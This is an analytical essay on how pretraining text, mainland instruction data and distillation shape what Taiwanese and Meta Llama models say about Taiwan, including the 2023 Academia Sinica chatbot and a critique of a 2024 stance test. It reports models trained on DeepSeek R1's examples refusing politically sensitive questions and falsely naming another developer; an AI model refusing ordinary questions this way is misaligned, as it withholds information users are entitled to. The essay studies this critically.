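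Private owners accounted for only 111 of 7,161 datasets in October 2026, according to BusinessNext's *台灣主權AI語料庫僅1%來自民間！想讓AI懂台灣，為何這麼難？* (2026). The ministry asks them to license their text for free, and Taiwan's copyright law has no specific exemption for AI training. In July 2025 a doctoral student at National Taiwan University shared a collection of Traditional Chinese text taken from an American open-source site. It included 140,000 Central News Agency articles, and the agency filed a criminal complaint. They settled, and the student apologized and took down the whole collection.

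How much text a team needs depends on what it wants to change. *Chat Vector* (2023) describes adapting the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to Traditional Chinese with 3.1 billion tokens. *Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B on a Single Consumer GPU* (2025) reports using about 2 billion tokens of news and articles, plus some court judgments, for a much smaller Llama. National projects use more. AI Singapore, which makes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asia, continued pretraining one of them on about 500 billion tokens, though half of that was English and code.

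| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Sovereign AI corpus, December 2025 | 0.6 billion |
| Continued pretraining of a 1-billion-weight Llama (2025) | about 2 billion |
| All Chinese in Llama 2's pretraining (rough estimate) | 2.6 billion |
| Continued pretraining in *Chat Vector* | 3.1 billion |
| Sovereign AI corpus, December 2026 | 6.5 billion |
| TAIDE's Gemma 3 model, continued pretraining and mid-training | 22 billion |
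| Taiwan-LLM, continued pretraining | 35.1 billion |
| TAIDE's first Llama 3 model, Traditional Chinese text | 43 billion |
| SEA-LION v4 based on Qwen, continued pretraining | about 100 billion |
| SEA-LION v4 based on Gemma, continued pretraining | about 500 billion |

In July iamhlb judged that the government's own data could barely support a decent round of continued pretraining. The corpus has more than quadrupled since then and is now big enough for a small project, but is still less than a sixth of what TAIDE used for Llama 3. Nobody could train a competitive model from scratch on it, since Meta used about 300 times as much text for Llama 2.

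Another option for people who think pretraining decides is to get Taiwanese text into the pretraining of foreign models. Hou, now deputy digital minister, says the ministry will work with AI developers at home and abroad so that more models learn from the corpus. The artist Wu Che-yu runs Taiwan.md, a website whose 1,123 articles are mainly meant for models like ChatGPT and Gemini to learn from. Neither effort can change the Llama models Meta has already released.

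### The research behind the argument

The best-known evidence that political leanings come from pretraining text is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), which studied much older models. It used the political compass test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 statements and gives a social score from liberal to conservative and an economic score from left to right, each between −10 and 10. The fourteen models and model families tested landed in all four quadrants. BERT and its relatives were generally more socially conservative than the GPT models, possibly because their training text had a higher proportion of books and a lower proportion of modern web pages.

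That comparison could have other explanations, so Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment. They continued the pretraining of two models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and Reddit posts of the same three kinds. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the most striking case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03.

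Most shifts were much smaller. On average, the Reddit collections changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and the news collections by 0.64. Feng and colleagues concluded that a model's existing bias is hard to change, though they suspected that the amount of new text and the length of training also mattered.

Both camps in Taiwan can cite these results. Continued pretraining, which local teams also use, moved the models in the expected direction, but usually not far. If social media also has more effect than news on larger models, Taiwan-LLM should have moved further than TAIDE, which relied more on news and official documents. That is far from certain, because RoBERTa and GPT-2 are tiny by today's standards and the test covers ordinary left-right politics. The experiment also didn't include supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to converse, so it can't show how much that would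 have changed the scores.

Supporters of this view can cite *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou and colleagues used just 1,000 example prompts and answers to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, TAIDE's 128,000 conversations taught the model how an assistant writes and very little about Taiwan. The Taiwan-LLM version without continued pretraining on local text is consistent with the hypothesis, since it showed no more knowledge of Taiwan than Meta's own chat model did.

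Later researchers accepted some of the hypothesis and criticized how Zhou and colleagues had supported it. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that the early experiments mostly tested chat style, which needs only cosmetic changes, and so couldn't show whether fine-tuning also teaches reasoning or new facts. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the superficial part of what a model gains from alignment and added only that part to the base model. This reproduced much of alignment's effect, especially on safety and toxic language, but not all of it. Refusing to discuss Taiwan's status resembles refusing a dangerous request, so a team might be able to add or remove such refusals without changing much else.

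*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis relied on terms like "knowledge" and "capabilities" without defining them precisely. Supporters therefore argued from quite different evidence, and critics could attack whichever meaning suited them. The paper offers a stricter definition based on information theory.

The vagueness matters for Taiwan because a political outlook isn't clearly knowledge or format. Llama's English training text almost certainly includes both Beijing's account of 1945 and Taipei's. A model that has learned both doesn't need new knowledge to use one rather than the other, and choosing between them looks a lot like choosing a format. So even if the hypothesis is right, fine-tuning could change how Llama frames Taiwan's status but fail to teach it the history of a small township that was never in its data.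 Hou's comparison to an accent has a related problem, because an accent is a matter of style, which fine-tuning is supposed to be good at teaching. iamhlb also cites studies in which fine-tuning changed models' answers about values.

### What a shortage of Taiwanese text can explain

A model trained on very little text about Taiwan should know little about it, and may invent a politician or get an election wrong. Scarcity can explain a pro-Beijing outlook only if most of the text about Taiwan that the model did see came from the mainland and took Beijing's side.

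There is some support for this in Chinese. TechNews' *日經亞洲：台灣發展本土生成式 AI，對抗中國內容影響* (2026) reports that the Chinese training data of the leading models come mainly from Simplified text on the web, where, as Ko found, PRC terms are much more common in writing about Taiwan. But most Simplified text isn't about Taiwan. Wu wants models to stop naming Xi Jinping as the head of state and to stop using the mainland word for video, 視頻, where people in Taiwan say 影片. A model could learn to say 視頻 from any mainland web page about films, but naming Xi requires text about who leads the country, or a model that assumes the person asking is in the PRC.

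If pretraining decides the answers, Llama's should lean American. About 90 percent of Llama 2's pretraining text was English. Among the documents that mentioned a nationality, 69.4 percent included the word "American" and 16.3 percent "Chinese", while "Taiwanese" wasn't in the top five. Meta called this a "Western skew". Chien Lee-feng, an industry member of the cabinet's Smart Nation task force, warned in 2023 and 2024 that English content influences ChatGPT's Chinese answers, which would become highly Americanized without users noticing. The Control Yuan quotes Chien a page before Lee, who expected mainland answers instead. Both could be right if the language of the question determines which part of the training text most affects the answer.

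Lin's rule about the country that trained the model also predicts an American outlook for Llama, but it doesn't clearly predict one for TAIDE, which Meta trained first and a Taiwanese team second. Lin hasn't applied the rule consistently either. According to iamhlb, Lin has cited tests in which some American models gave mainland answers, and explained this by the Simplified Chinese in their training data, not by the developer's nationality.

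An American outlook would be easy to mistake for a Taiwanese one. American writers usually treat Taiwan as separately governed and attribute the claim that it belongs to the PRC to Beijing, so a model trained on their work should answer that the PRC does not govern the island. A Taiwanese model that gives the same answer may have inherited it from Llama. The two outlooks differ more in their assumptions. American writers are more likely than Taiwanese ones to call Taiwan a "self-governing island" and to discuss it as a problem in relations between Washington and Beijing, and less likely to treat the ROC as an ordinary state. TAIDE's essay about the old photograph counted years from the founding of the ROC, which is hard to explain by Llama's English training text. If Meta's own Llama 3 dated the photograph the same way when given the same Chinese prompt, the habit would have to come from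 the Chinese text in Llama 3's original training data.

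## The view that the origin of the instruction data decides

Another explanation is that a model's outlook comes from whoever wrote the example answers in its instruction data, not from the country that trained it, as Lin's rule holds. On this view, the model should describe Taiwan much as those writers did, regardless of which company pretrained it and how much Taiwanese text a local team added.

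If the origin of the instruction data decides how a model answers, Taiwan-LLM, which was trained to imitate GPT-3.5, should sound like an American chatbot despite the Taiwanese text it was trained on. TAIDE's answers should reflect both the team and the Llama 2 models that generated its conversations. The view makes no prediction for Llama-3-Taiwan because its synthetic examples came from an unnamed model.

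This view most clearly predicts that a Llama model trained on answers from the mainland will describe Taiwan as Beijing does. Two groups have trained such models. One, at Academia Sinica in Taipei, didn't intend the result. The other, the mainland company DeepSeek, wanted to pass on its own model's reasoning skills.

### The Academia Sinica chatbot

On 6 October 2023, researchers at Academia Sinica's Chinese Knowledge and Information Processing (CKIP) laboratory put a chatbot called CKIP-Llama-2-7b online for the public to try. They had retrained the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion weights, to handle Traditional Chinese better.

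Users soon posted answers that fit China rather than Taiwan. Most of the answers in the table come from Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023). The one about the constitution comes from Ting and Chung's *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (2023).

| Question | The chatbot's answer | Answer for Taiwan in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the national leader? | Xi Jinping | Tsai Ing-wen |
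| When is National Day? | 1 October | 10 October |
| What is the national anthem? | "March of the Volunteers" | "Three Principles of the People" |
| What does the constitution say? | Material from the PRC's constitution | The ROC's constitution |
| What is your nationality? | Chinese | Most people in Taiwan would say Taiwanese |
| Who created you? | Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Academia Sinica |

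The first four answers are correct for the PRC. At least some of the questions didn't mention Taiwan, including one that Global Voices, an international network of citizen journalists, gives as "Who is our country's leader?" The chatbot interpreted "our country" as the PRC and named its leader correctly. Taiwan-LLM, by contrast, assumed a Taiwanese context when it interpreted "NTU" as the university in Taipei.

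The academy took the chatbot down on Monday, 9 October, the day before Taiwan's National Day. Before it went offline, reporters from the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, asked it more direct questions. *Taiwan ‘self-developed’ AI language model says ‘the island belongs to China’* (2023) reports that the chatbot answered "China" when asked which country Taiwan island belongs to, and "yes" when asked whether the island belongs to China.

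The reporters then lowered a setting called top-K to below 50 and repeated the first question. Top-K limits the model's choice of each next token to the K most probable ones, so a lower value makes unlikely answers rarer. The chatbot now answered "the People's Republic of China", which, unlike "China" alone, can't mean the ROC.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. The reporters give only one answer to each version of a question, so the change may have been due to chance. The yes-or-no question also tends to prompt a yes, and they don't say whether they asked the opposite, such as whether Taiwan is independent. A small model might have answered yes to that too. The open question is better evidence, though its wording implies that Taiwan belongs to some country.

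### The academy's two explanations

At first, Academia Sinica mostly played down the project. It said on the Monday that the chatbot was a partial result of individual researchers' work and not an official product, Ting and Chung reported. It also said the chatbot wasn't meant to be a Taiwanese ChatGPT and had nothing to do with TAIDE. The researchers wanted Llama 2 to process Traditional Chinese better, and the model could write analyses of people and events from the Ming and Qing dynasties (1368–1912). The researcher in charge said the project hadn't been designed for questions about the anthem, National Day or the constitution, and attributed the answers to "hallucinations", false statements that a model makes up.

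The remark about design is fair, since a tool for Ming history doesn't need to answer questions about who is president. The project was also tiny. The Global Times, citing Taiwanese media, put its cost at NT$300,000, or about US$9,300. According to Global Voices, the academy described the team as small and short of money.

Hallucination is a much less convincing explanation, because made-up answers about anthems and holidays should be wrong in many different ways, but this model kept giving the PRC's anthem and holidays.

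The academy later explained that the researchers had converted Chinese datasets from Simplified to Traditional characters to save time, according to an editorial in the Taipei Times (2023). James Liao, the academy's president, attributed the early release to one researcher who was in a hurry and wanted the public to help with testing. Liao said the academy had learned that Traditional Chinese data matter in their own right, and he promised a system of checks, Radio Free Asia reported. The editorial also mentions a special task force.

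The Global Times presented the incident as an embarrassment for Taiwan. Its headline put "self-developed" in quotation marks, and the article said Taiwanese media had "bragged" about the model. Citing those media, it listed the training material as Ming and Qing documents, the Traditional Chinese version of Wikipedia and classical Chinese texts, but didn't mention any mainland instruction data. A reader could easily conclude that a model trained on Taiwan's own sources had independently agreed with Beijing. The paper published the story just after midnight on 10 October, so it may not have known about the converted data. But it reported the answer about Fudan and Shanghai, and complained that Taiwan had given no clear explanation for it.

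Politicians from both of Taiwan's main parties treated the incident as a security problem. Fan Yun, a legislator from the governing DPP, called it a matter of "cognitive warfare", Radio Free Asia reported. Sean Liao of the KMT worried that developers were bringing mainland data into Taiwan's systems without anyone noticing, and thought this more dangerous than TikTok, according to Global Voices. The incident also prompted the Control Yuan's investigation into the shortage of Taiwanese training text. The researchers chose the data themselves, and there is no sign that anyone in Beijing planned the answers.

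### What went into the model

The academy told Ting and Chung that the training data came mostly from Traditional Chinese Wikipedia, abstracts of Taiwanese theses and the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist (COIG), a mainland project that publishes instruction data. The Wikipedia text is less Taiwanese than it sounds, because Chinese Wikipedia is a single edition that software displays in either Traditional or Simplified characters. Still, the model named Xi as its leader even though it had a Taiwanese developer, some Taiwanese training text and output in Traditional characters.

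Global Voices names the instruction data as "COIG-CP" and dolly-15k and calls both mainland Chinese datasets. "COIG-CP" is a misspelling of COIG-PC, the project's "prompt collection", which covers a wide range of language tasks in Chinese and does come from the mainland. But dolly-15k was published by the American company Databricks in April 2023, and the company's employees wrote its roughly 15,000 prompts and answers in English. The academy's researchers presumably used a Chinese translation, which may explain the mistake. Whoever translated it, dolly-15k is an unlikely source for the answer that Xi Jinping is Taiwan's leader.

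COIG is a much likelier source. Its first release included questions from mainland school and civil service exams, as well as examples meant to teach values. The correct answer to an exam question about National Day would be 1 October, even if the question's writer wasn't thinking about Taiwan. In a slightly different account quoted by Radio Free Asia, information technology expert Kun-Lin Hsieh said the data came from Stardust AI, a Beijing company, along with other dialogue material in Simplified characters. In both accounts, the model imitates answers written for mainland users.

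The instruction data may not fully explain the chatbot's answers, though. Radio Free Asia reported that the chatbot was partly based on Atom-7b as well as Llama 2. *The Best Chinese Llama Large Language Model*, a page by Atom's developers, calls Atom a Chinese pretrained model based on Llama 2. The developers, a group of mainland programmers and a company called AtomEcho, continued Llama 2's pretraining on a large amount of Chinese text, according to the Chinese Llama Community's *Atom-7B*. The text included web pages, books, blogs, news, official announcements and novels, as well as 200 gigabytes from WuDao, a mainland text collection.

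The simplest explanation for the two base models is that the academy's researchers started from Atom and named Llama 2 as well because Atom was built on it. They may instead have used the two models for different versions. Blending them would have been hard, because Atom's developers enlarged the vocabulary to 65,000 entries, about twice as many as in Llama 2, so the parts of the two models that handle tokens no longer match.

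If they did start from Atom, the chatbot had already been trained on mainland text, with the same kind of training that TAIDE's team later gave Llama 2. Atom could therefore have named Xi and 1 October before anyone in Taipei trained it on COIG.

### Which source gave which answer

Lee Yuh-jye of Academia Sinica blamed an even earlier stage, saying in the Taipei Times that the problem had been traced to web content from China that the chatbot was exposed to through Llama 2. That could explain the answers about the leader and National Day. Chinese text is a small share of Llama 2's training data, but it still includes a lot of pages, and many of them must mention 1 October. A question in Chinese about "our country" could lead the model to repeat what those pages say.

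This view can't easily explain what the chatbot said about its own origins. The Global Times, citing Taiwan's Central News Agency, quoted its full answer. The chatbot said that Fudan's natural language processing group and the Shanghai laboratory had jointly developed it, and that its birthday was 7 February 2023. It also said that its nationality was Chinese, that it lived on the Shanghai laboratory's servers and that it could speak Chinese and English.

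Meta's pretraining data for Llama 2 end in September 2022, five months before that birthday. The model could have made up the date, but the rest of the answer is too specific to be a lucky guess. It reads like an answer that a developer writes to teach a chatbot who made it. Fudan's laboratory released a chatbot called MOSS in February 2023 and later published training conversations for it, so MOSS is the most likely source. The text must have reached the academy's model after Meta finished pretraining, through a mainland instruction dataset or Atom.

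| Text the model trained on | Could it explain Xi and 1 October? | Could it explain the Fudan answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's pretraining data for Llama 2 | Yes, though little of it was Chinese | Very unlikely, because the data end in September 2022 |
| Atom's continued pretraining data | Yes | Possibly, if they included chatbot conversations |
| COIG instruction data | Yes | Yes, if they included answers from MOSS or a similar chatbot |
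| Dolly-15k | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Wikipedia and Taiwanese thesis abstracts | Unlikely | Very unlikely |

Mainland instruction data are the best single explanation, because they could account for every strange answer and the academy blamed converted data. Atom probably contributed to the answers about the leader, the anthem and National Day. Lee's explanation can't be ruled out for those answers, but they can be explained without it.

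The answer about Fudan may also help explain the others. A model that learns to describe itself as a Chinese assistant living in Shanghai might also treat the PRC as "our country", even if no training example mentions the anthem. A small number of examples could then change many answers. This is only a guess about how the model generalized, but it fits the consistency of the answers better than hallucination does.

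Anyone with copies of the data could check most of this. Searching COIG-PC for Fudan's name would show whether the self-description came from there. A better test would fine-tune Llama 2 and Atom separately on COIG-PC and Dolly-15k, producing four models. If the instruction data determine the answer, both COIG models should name Xi and neither Dolly model should. If Atom's pretraining determines it, both Atom models should name Xi. If all four name Xi, Lee was right about Llama 2. The Global Times reported that the academy's download links had disappeared, but this test doesn't need the original chatbot. The whole original project cost about US$9,300, so the test shouldn't cost much.

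### Converted characters, unchanged answers

Other Taiwanese researchers shared the academy researchers' belief that conversion would make mainland data suitable for Taiwan. Even after the incident, Eric Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Artificial Intelligence Association, told the Taipei Times that Taiwanese researchers prevent Chinese influence on their models by either converting Simplified characters to Traditional ones or leaving out material from China altogether. Huang warned that leaving it out could leave a model with too little data and make its hallucinations worse.

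Converting simplified characters to traditional ones doesn't change the content. A mainland dataset might, for example, ask 我国的国庆节是哪一天？ ("When is our country's National Day?") and give the answer 10月1日 (1 October). After conversion, the question would read 我國的國慶節是哪一天？, which looks normal in Taipei. The software would leave the answer as it is, because its characters are the same in both scripts.

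Converting mainland instruction data to Traditional characters may even make things worse. Fine-tuning on the converted data trains the model to give mainland answers to prompts in Traditional characters, which people in Taiwan use, rather than to prompts in Simplified characters.

Ko found that Traditional text about Taiwan uses Beijing's terms less often than Simplified text does, so script would have worked in Taiwan's favour if the training data had not been converted. Training on converted data weakens the link between script and viewpoint. If the researchers had left COIG in Simplified characters, the model might have given more of the mainland answers only to users who write in Simplified. It would probably still have given some to users who write in Traditional, because models also carry over what they learn from one script to the other.

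A team short of data can sort through mainland examples instead of converting or discarding them all. An exercise on fractions is harmless in Taiwan once the characters and a few words are changed. Questions about civics, history or the chatbot's own identity need new answers or must be removed, but they are hard to find among a huge number of examples. A search for Beijing's set phrases would miss most of the errors here, because neither "The national leader is Xi Jinping" nor a sentence about living on a server in Shanghai contains any of the phrases on Ko's list. A search for phrases like "our country" and "I was developed by" would have worked better, and so would asking the finished chatbot a dozen basic questions before releasing it.

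### Llama models trained on DeepSeek's answers

DeepSeek's case avoids the main problem with the academy's chatbot, because the company did no continued pretraining. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, along with six smaller models. It made the smaller models by distillation, which here means supervised fine-tuning on examples from a stronger model. According to its report on R1, DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems with solutions generated during R1's development. The rest covered tasks such as writing, factual questions, translation and what the model should say about itself, and some of these came from the training data for an earlier DeepSeek model.

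Two of the six are Llama models. DeepSeek started the one with 8 billion weights from Llama 3.1 and the one with 70 billion from Llama 3.3, which Meta had already trained for conversation. The other four started from Alibaba's Qwen models.

The aim was to give small models R1's ability in mathematics and coding, and in those areas the small models came close to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini. But R1 also refuses many political questions. By the time DeepSeek released it, PRC rules for generative AI services forbade content inciting secession or undermining national unity, as Global Voices notes. COIG and MOSS first appeared before those rules took effect in August 2023. The academy's chatbot therefore probably picked up ordinary mainland assumptions, while R1's refusals look more like the result of deliberate training.

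In *R1dacted*, Naseh and colleagues (2025) tested whether R1's refusals carried over to the six models distilled from it. They collected 10,030 prompts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, choosing ones that R1 refused and other models answered, and gave them all to each distilled model, for a total of 60,180 prompts. According to Ko's summary, the main findings are that R1's censorship persists across languages and transfers to its distilled models.

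Naseh and colleagues reproduce a refusal that closely resembles the academy's case. Instead of answering a sensitive question, a distilled model introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1, "an AI assistant independently developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek", and referred the user to the official documentation. Meta and Alibaba had released all six starting models before R1 came out, so the model can only have learned the name from DeepSeek's examples, just as the academy's chatbot must have learned Fudan's name from someone else's examples.

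In a few cases the distilled models wrote some reasoning, not all of it coherent, before refusing. They may have learned R1's reasoning and its refusals separately and combined them badly. Most of DeepSeek's examples were reasoning problems unrelated to politics, so the refusals probably came from a small part of the data.

Among the six models, the result is more informative for the distilled Llama models than for the Qwen ones. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, is also subject to the PRC's rules, so a refusal from a distilled Qwen model could come from Alibaba's training as well as DeepSeek's. Meta had no reason to train Llama to avoid subjects that embarrass Beijing, so when a distilled Llama model refuses a question that Meta's version answers, DeepSeek's fine-tuning is the only plausible cause. Ko's summary doesn't separate the two families, although only the Llama models test whether fine-tuning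 is enough to cause refusals without any mainland pretraining.

Naseh and colleagues chose only prompts that R1 had refused. These prompts are good for detecting refusals passed on by R1, but the share that a distilled model refuses would greatly overstate how often it refuses ordinary political questions. The prompts also cover many subjects besides Taiwan.

Refusing to answer is also different from giving Beijing's answer. A model that won't discuss Taiwan's status gives its user neither side's case, which suits Beijing, but it doesn't tell anyone that Taiwan belongs to the PRC. Refusing is probably easier for a model to learn too, since one stock reply fits thousands of questions. The academy's chatbot went further and gave the PRC's answers, though it had probably also been through continued pretraining on mainland text.

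The two cases therefore make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The DeepSeek case shows that supervised fine-tuning alone can pass on a mainland model's political behaviour, and the academy's case shows how far a retrained Llama can move toward Beijing's account, even when its developers are in Taipei. Together they make it likely that fine-tuning on mainland answers can greatly change what a Llama model says about Taiwan. They are weaker evidence that Taiwanese answers would move it equally far the other way. Llama probably already leaned toward Taipei's account, which left less room to move, and the Taiwanese teams used far fewer examples about politics than a company under the PRC's rules would need.

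Existing models allow a closer test. In February 2026 Ko put ten questions about Taiwan to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which passed nine of them in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek made its larger Llama model from the same release, but Ko didn't test it. Asking DeepSeek's model the same questions under the same settings would isolate the effect of DeepSeek's supervised fine-tuning.

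## Whether the Taiwanese models answer differently from Llama

Only one published study has tested Taiwanese, American and mainland models on the same questions about Taiwan and China. Lin and Fan (2024) tested eight models for their five-page paper, *Unveiling Language-Driven Political Stances in Large Language Models*, which they presented at a computational linguistics conference in Taipei that November. Yu-Ting Lin was at a Taipei high school, and Yao-Chung Fan was at National Chung Hsing University. Yu-Ting Lin is not the Yen-Ting Lin who built Taiwan-LLM.

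In the test, Llama-3-Taiwan answered much like Meta's Llama, while TAIDE, the Taiwanese government's model, gave answers that favored Beijing's position more than three times as often. Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of retraining, because the test had only 20 statements and didn't include the exact Llama release that either Taiwanese model was built on.

### Twenty statements, eight models

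Lin and Fan found few suitable questions about cross-strait relations online, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate 20 statements and edited them for clarity and relevance. They put each statement to the models in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English. The paper describes only one of the statements, which is about whether the model would support Taiwan declaring independence, but they posted the full list and the models' responses on GitHub.

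The prompt asked whether the model agreed or disagreed and encouraged it to pick a side. It ended with "My answer is:", which the model had to continue. Lin and Fan set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0.01. At that setting, a model gives practically the same answer every time.

They labelled each answer as close to the PRC government's official position, opposed to it, or neutral, and counted refusals separately. From the labels they calculated the PRC-aligned share:

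PRC-aligned share = C ÷ (C + W) × 100

C is the number of answers that support the PRC government's position, and W is the number that oppose it. The share excludes neutral answers and refusals. In Traditional Chinese, Llama 3.1 supported the PRC government's position on three statements and opposed it on 17, so its share is 3 ÷ 20, or 15 percent. For most of the models, changing one answer moves the share by five percentage points.

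| Model | Made by | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 15% (3 of 20) | 15% (3 of 20) | 10% (2 of 20) |
| Llama-3-Taiwan-8B-Instruct-DPO | Project TAME, Taiwan | 5% (1 of 20) | 20% (4 of 20) | 5% (1 of 20) |
| TAIDE-LX-7B-Chat | TAIDE, Taiwan | 40% (8 of 20) | 45% (9 of 20) | 55% (11 of 20) |
| Breeze-7B-Instruct | MediaTek, Taiwan | 10% (2 of 20) | 16% (3 of 19) | 10% (2 of 20) |
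| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Alibaba, PRC | 55% (11 of 20) | 75% (15 of 20) | 45% (9 of 20) |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | Zhipu AI, PRC | 40% (8 of 20) | 60% (12 of 20) | 15% (3 of 20) |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 01.AI, PRC | 30% (6 of 20) | 35% (7 of 20) | 30% (6 of 20) |
| InternLM2.5-7B-Chat | Shanghai AI Laboratory, PRC | 40% (2 of 5) | 73% (8 of 11) | 75% (3 of 4) |

InternLM's figures are nearly useless in Traditional Chinese and English, because it took a side on only five statements in Traditional Chinese and four in English. Its 75 percent in English is three answers out of four. The other models took a side every time, except when Breeze gave a neutral answer about declaring independence in Simplified Chinese (Lin and Fan's chart shows its share in that language as 15 percent). MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, built this version of Breeze on a model from the French company Mistral, so its answers aren't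 evidence of what retraining does to Llama.

### Two statements apart

Llama-3-Taiwan's answers matched Beijing's position on one statement in Traditional Chinese, the script its makers trained it on, while Llama 3.1's matched on three. In English, Llama-3-Taiwan's answers matched on one statement and Llama 3.1's on two. In Simplified Chinese, Llama-3-Taiwan's matched on four and Llama 3.1's on three.

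Fisher's exact test measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in Traditional Chinese. The two models gave 40 answers between them, four of which were PRC-aligned. If the 40 answers were shuffled and dealt into two piles of 20, the four PRC-aligned ones would land two and two about 40 percent of the time, and would split three to one or four to none the other 60 percent. The chance of a split at least as uneven as the real one, called the p-value, is therefore 0.60. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as real, so these answers don't show that the Taiwanese model differs from Llama.

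The results don't show that the two models are alike either, because Llama was already near the bottom of the scale, with only three PRC-aligned answers out of 20. Even if Llama-3-Taiwan had rejected Beijing's position on all 20 statements, the difference would not have been statistically significant, because randomly shuffling the two models' answers into two equal piles would put all three PRC-aligned answers in the same pile 23 percent of the time. Statisticians call this a floor effect. Llama would have needed at least five PRC-aligned answers for a drop to zero to pass the usual threshold.

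TAIDE's backers argued that foreign models answer questions about Taiwan from a Chinese perspective, but Llama 3.1 mostly didn't on these statements. It opposed Beijing's position 17 times out of 20 in both Chinese scripts. A fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided only about once in 400 sets of 20 tosses. The larger Llama 3.3 did about as well on Ko's ten questions, so a Taiwanese team again had very little to correct. If the aim was to stop Llama from agreeing with Beijing, Meta had mostly done that by 2024. The backers could reply that they worry more about how a model describes Taiwan than about which side it picks, and a test of agreement doesn't measure that.

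Suppose retraining really does lower the PRC-aligned share from 15 to 5 percent. With 20 statements for each model, Fisher's test would detect the change only about 7 percent of the time. The usual formula for the number of statements needed is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.15 and 0.05, and p̄ is their average, 0.10. The 1.96 sets the threshold at a p-value of 0.05, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. The formula gives about 140 statements for each model, or about 160 with a standard correction for counts being whole numbers. That is seven or eight times as many as Lin and Fan used.

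Because both models answered the same list, a test that paired their answers statement by statement could work with fewer statements. It would count only the statements on which the models took different sides. Even with this test, the difference here would not be statistically significant. In Traditional Chinese, Llama-3-Taiwan and Llama 3.1 disagreed on at most four statements, and the p-value would be at least 0.5 whichever statements those were.

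### The script of the question

Llama-3-Taiwan gave one PRC-aligned answer when the statements were in Traditional characters and four when the same statements were in Simplified, while Llama 3.1 gave three in each script. Training on Traditional text may have mainly changed how the model answers Traditional prompts. Its Simplified answers would then still mostly reflect Meta's original training, which would explain why its count there is close to Llama 3.1's. But the difference comes from about three statements, and even if every change went in the same direction, the p-value would be 0.25.

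Lin and Fan report that language had a statistically significant effect across all eight models (p = 0.013). The models gave PRC-aligned answers 41 times out of 145 in Traditional Chinese, 61 out of 150 in Simplified and 37 out of 144 in English. Lin and Fan don't name their test, but a chi-square test, which compares counts with what chance would predict, gives the same p-value for these totals. This test treats all 439 answers as unrelated, although they respond to the same 20 statements, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than a p-value of 0.013 normally means.

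Nearly all of the effect comes from the mainland models. Their combined share was 42 percent in Traditional Chinese, 59 percent in Simplified and 33 percent in English. For Llama 3.1 and the three Taiwanese models together, it was 18 percent in Traditional, 24 percent in Simplified and 20 percent in English. These figures give little sign that a user in Taiwan gets different political answers from Meta's Llama by writing in one script or the other.

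### No model next to its own base

Lin and Fan called Llama 3.1 their control and chose it because it was the best-known open model. It was a reasonable choice for comparing countries, which was their aim, but a poor one for measuring the effect of retraining, because neither Taiwanese team had started from it.

TAIDE-LX-7B was built on Llama 2, which wasn't tested. The gap between TAIDE and Llama 3.1 therefore reflects both the TAIDE team's retraining of Llama 2 and everything Meta improved between 2023 and 2024, including a much larger training set. The published results don't show whether the retraining made the model's answers less or more favourable to Beijing. TAIDE agreed with Beijing on eight of the 20 statements in Traditional Chinese, but Llama 2 could have agreed on 12, for example, or on only two.

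Llama-3-Taiwan is a closer match, but it started from Llama 3, which Meta released three months before Llama 3.1. Lin and Fan also tested the version trained with DPO. A difference between this version and Llama 3.1 could come from the continued pretraining, the fine-tuning, the DPO or Meta's changes between releases, and some of these effects could cancel each other out.

When the Taiwanese team measured knowledge, it used a better baseline, Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. In Taiwan LLM's model card, the DPO version of Llama-3-Taiwan, which Lin and Fan later used, got 16 more questions right than Meta's model on Taiwan Truthful QA. The retraining evidently taught the model a good deal about Taiwan. Neither the card nor Lin and Chen's paper on the earlier Taiwan-LLM includes such a comparison for political stance.

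The card also includes a warning to always set a system message, and its examples identify the model as "Twllm", created by the "TAiwan Mixture of Expert" project. Lin and Fan don't mention a system message in the text of their paper. If they didn't use one, their result may understate how Taiwanese the model sounds to people who follow the card's advice.

### No repeat since 2024

The developers have since replaced the models tested here. TAIDE has moved from Llama to Gemma, while MediaTek has moved to Llama. According to *The Breeze 2 Herd of Models* (2025), MediaTek made two new versions of Breeze, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, by continuing the pretraining of Llama 3.2 on Traditional Chinese text. Testers could therefore now also use Breeze to study how retraining affects Llama.

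The developer of Taiwan-LLM later released *Llama 3.1 Taiwan 8B*, which is named after the Llama version that Lin and Fan used as their control. If it was built from that version, it would be a much closer match for the control than either Taiwanese Llama model in the study.

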